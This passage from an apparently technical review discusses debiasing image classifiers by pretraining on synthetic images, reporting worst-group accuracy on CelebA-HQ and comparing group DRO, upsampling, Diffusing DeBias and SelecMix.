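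Part of the gain from synthetic images comes from having more images, whether or not they are balanced. On CelebA-HQ, with smiling as the label and gender as the bias attribute, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images. Pretraining on synthetic images with the same bias as the real ones raised it to 69.6%, and pretraining on balanced ones raised it to 82.3%. Balance therefore accounts for a little over half of the 23-point gain.

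Averaged over three datasets and all levels of bias, synthetic pretraining raised the worst-group accuracy of group-balanced upsampling and group DRO by 13 points each, and of last-layer retraining by 4. Pretraining followed by ordinary training on the real images reached 70.3%, and upsampling during this second stage added about 3 points. Because the real images are still biased, the second stage can teach the bias again, and upsampling helps counteract this.

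Another remedy is to mix the sources and treat each combination of bias attribute and source as a separate group for group DRO or upsampling. Compared with just adding a balanced synthetic set, this raised average worst-group accuracy from 52.6% to 69.0%, still slightly below two-stage training without group balancing. It also doubles the number of groups and leaves the real conflicting groups as small as before. Diffusing DeBias avoids the problem by never training its final network on synthetic images. The basic version of SelecMix trains only on mixtures, so the presence of a faint second image carries no information about the label.

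None of these remedies corrects a generator that fails to produce the right images. Qraitem and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion has biases of its own and that diffusion models sometimes fail to follow prompts that combine several elements. Prompts for unusual pairings of object and background are of this kind, so a set with balanced prompts may not have balanced images. Someone would have to check a sample of the generated images, which requires some of the labelling that synthesis was meant to avoid.
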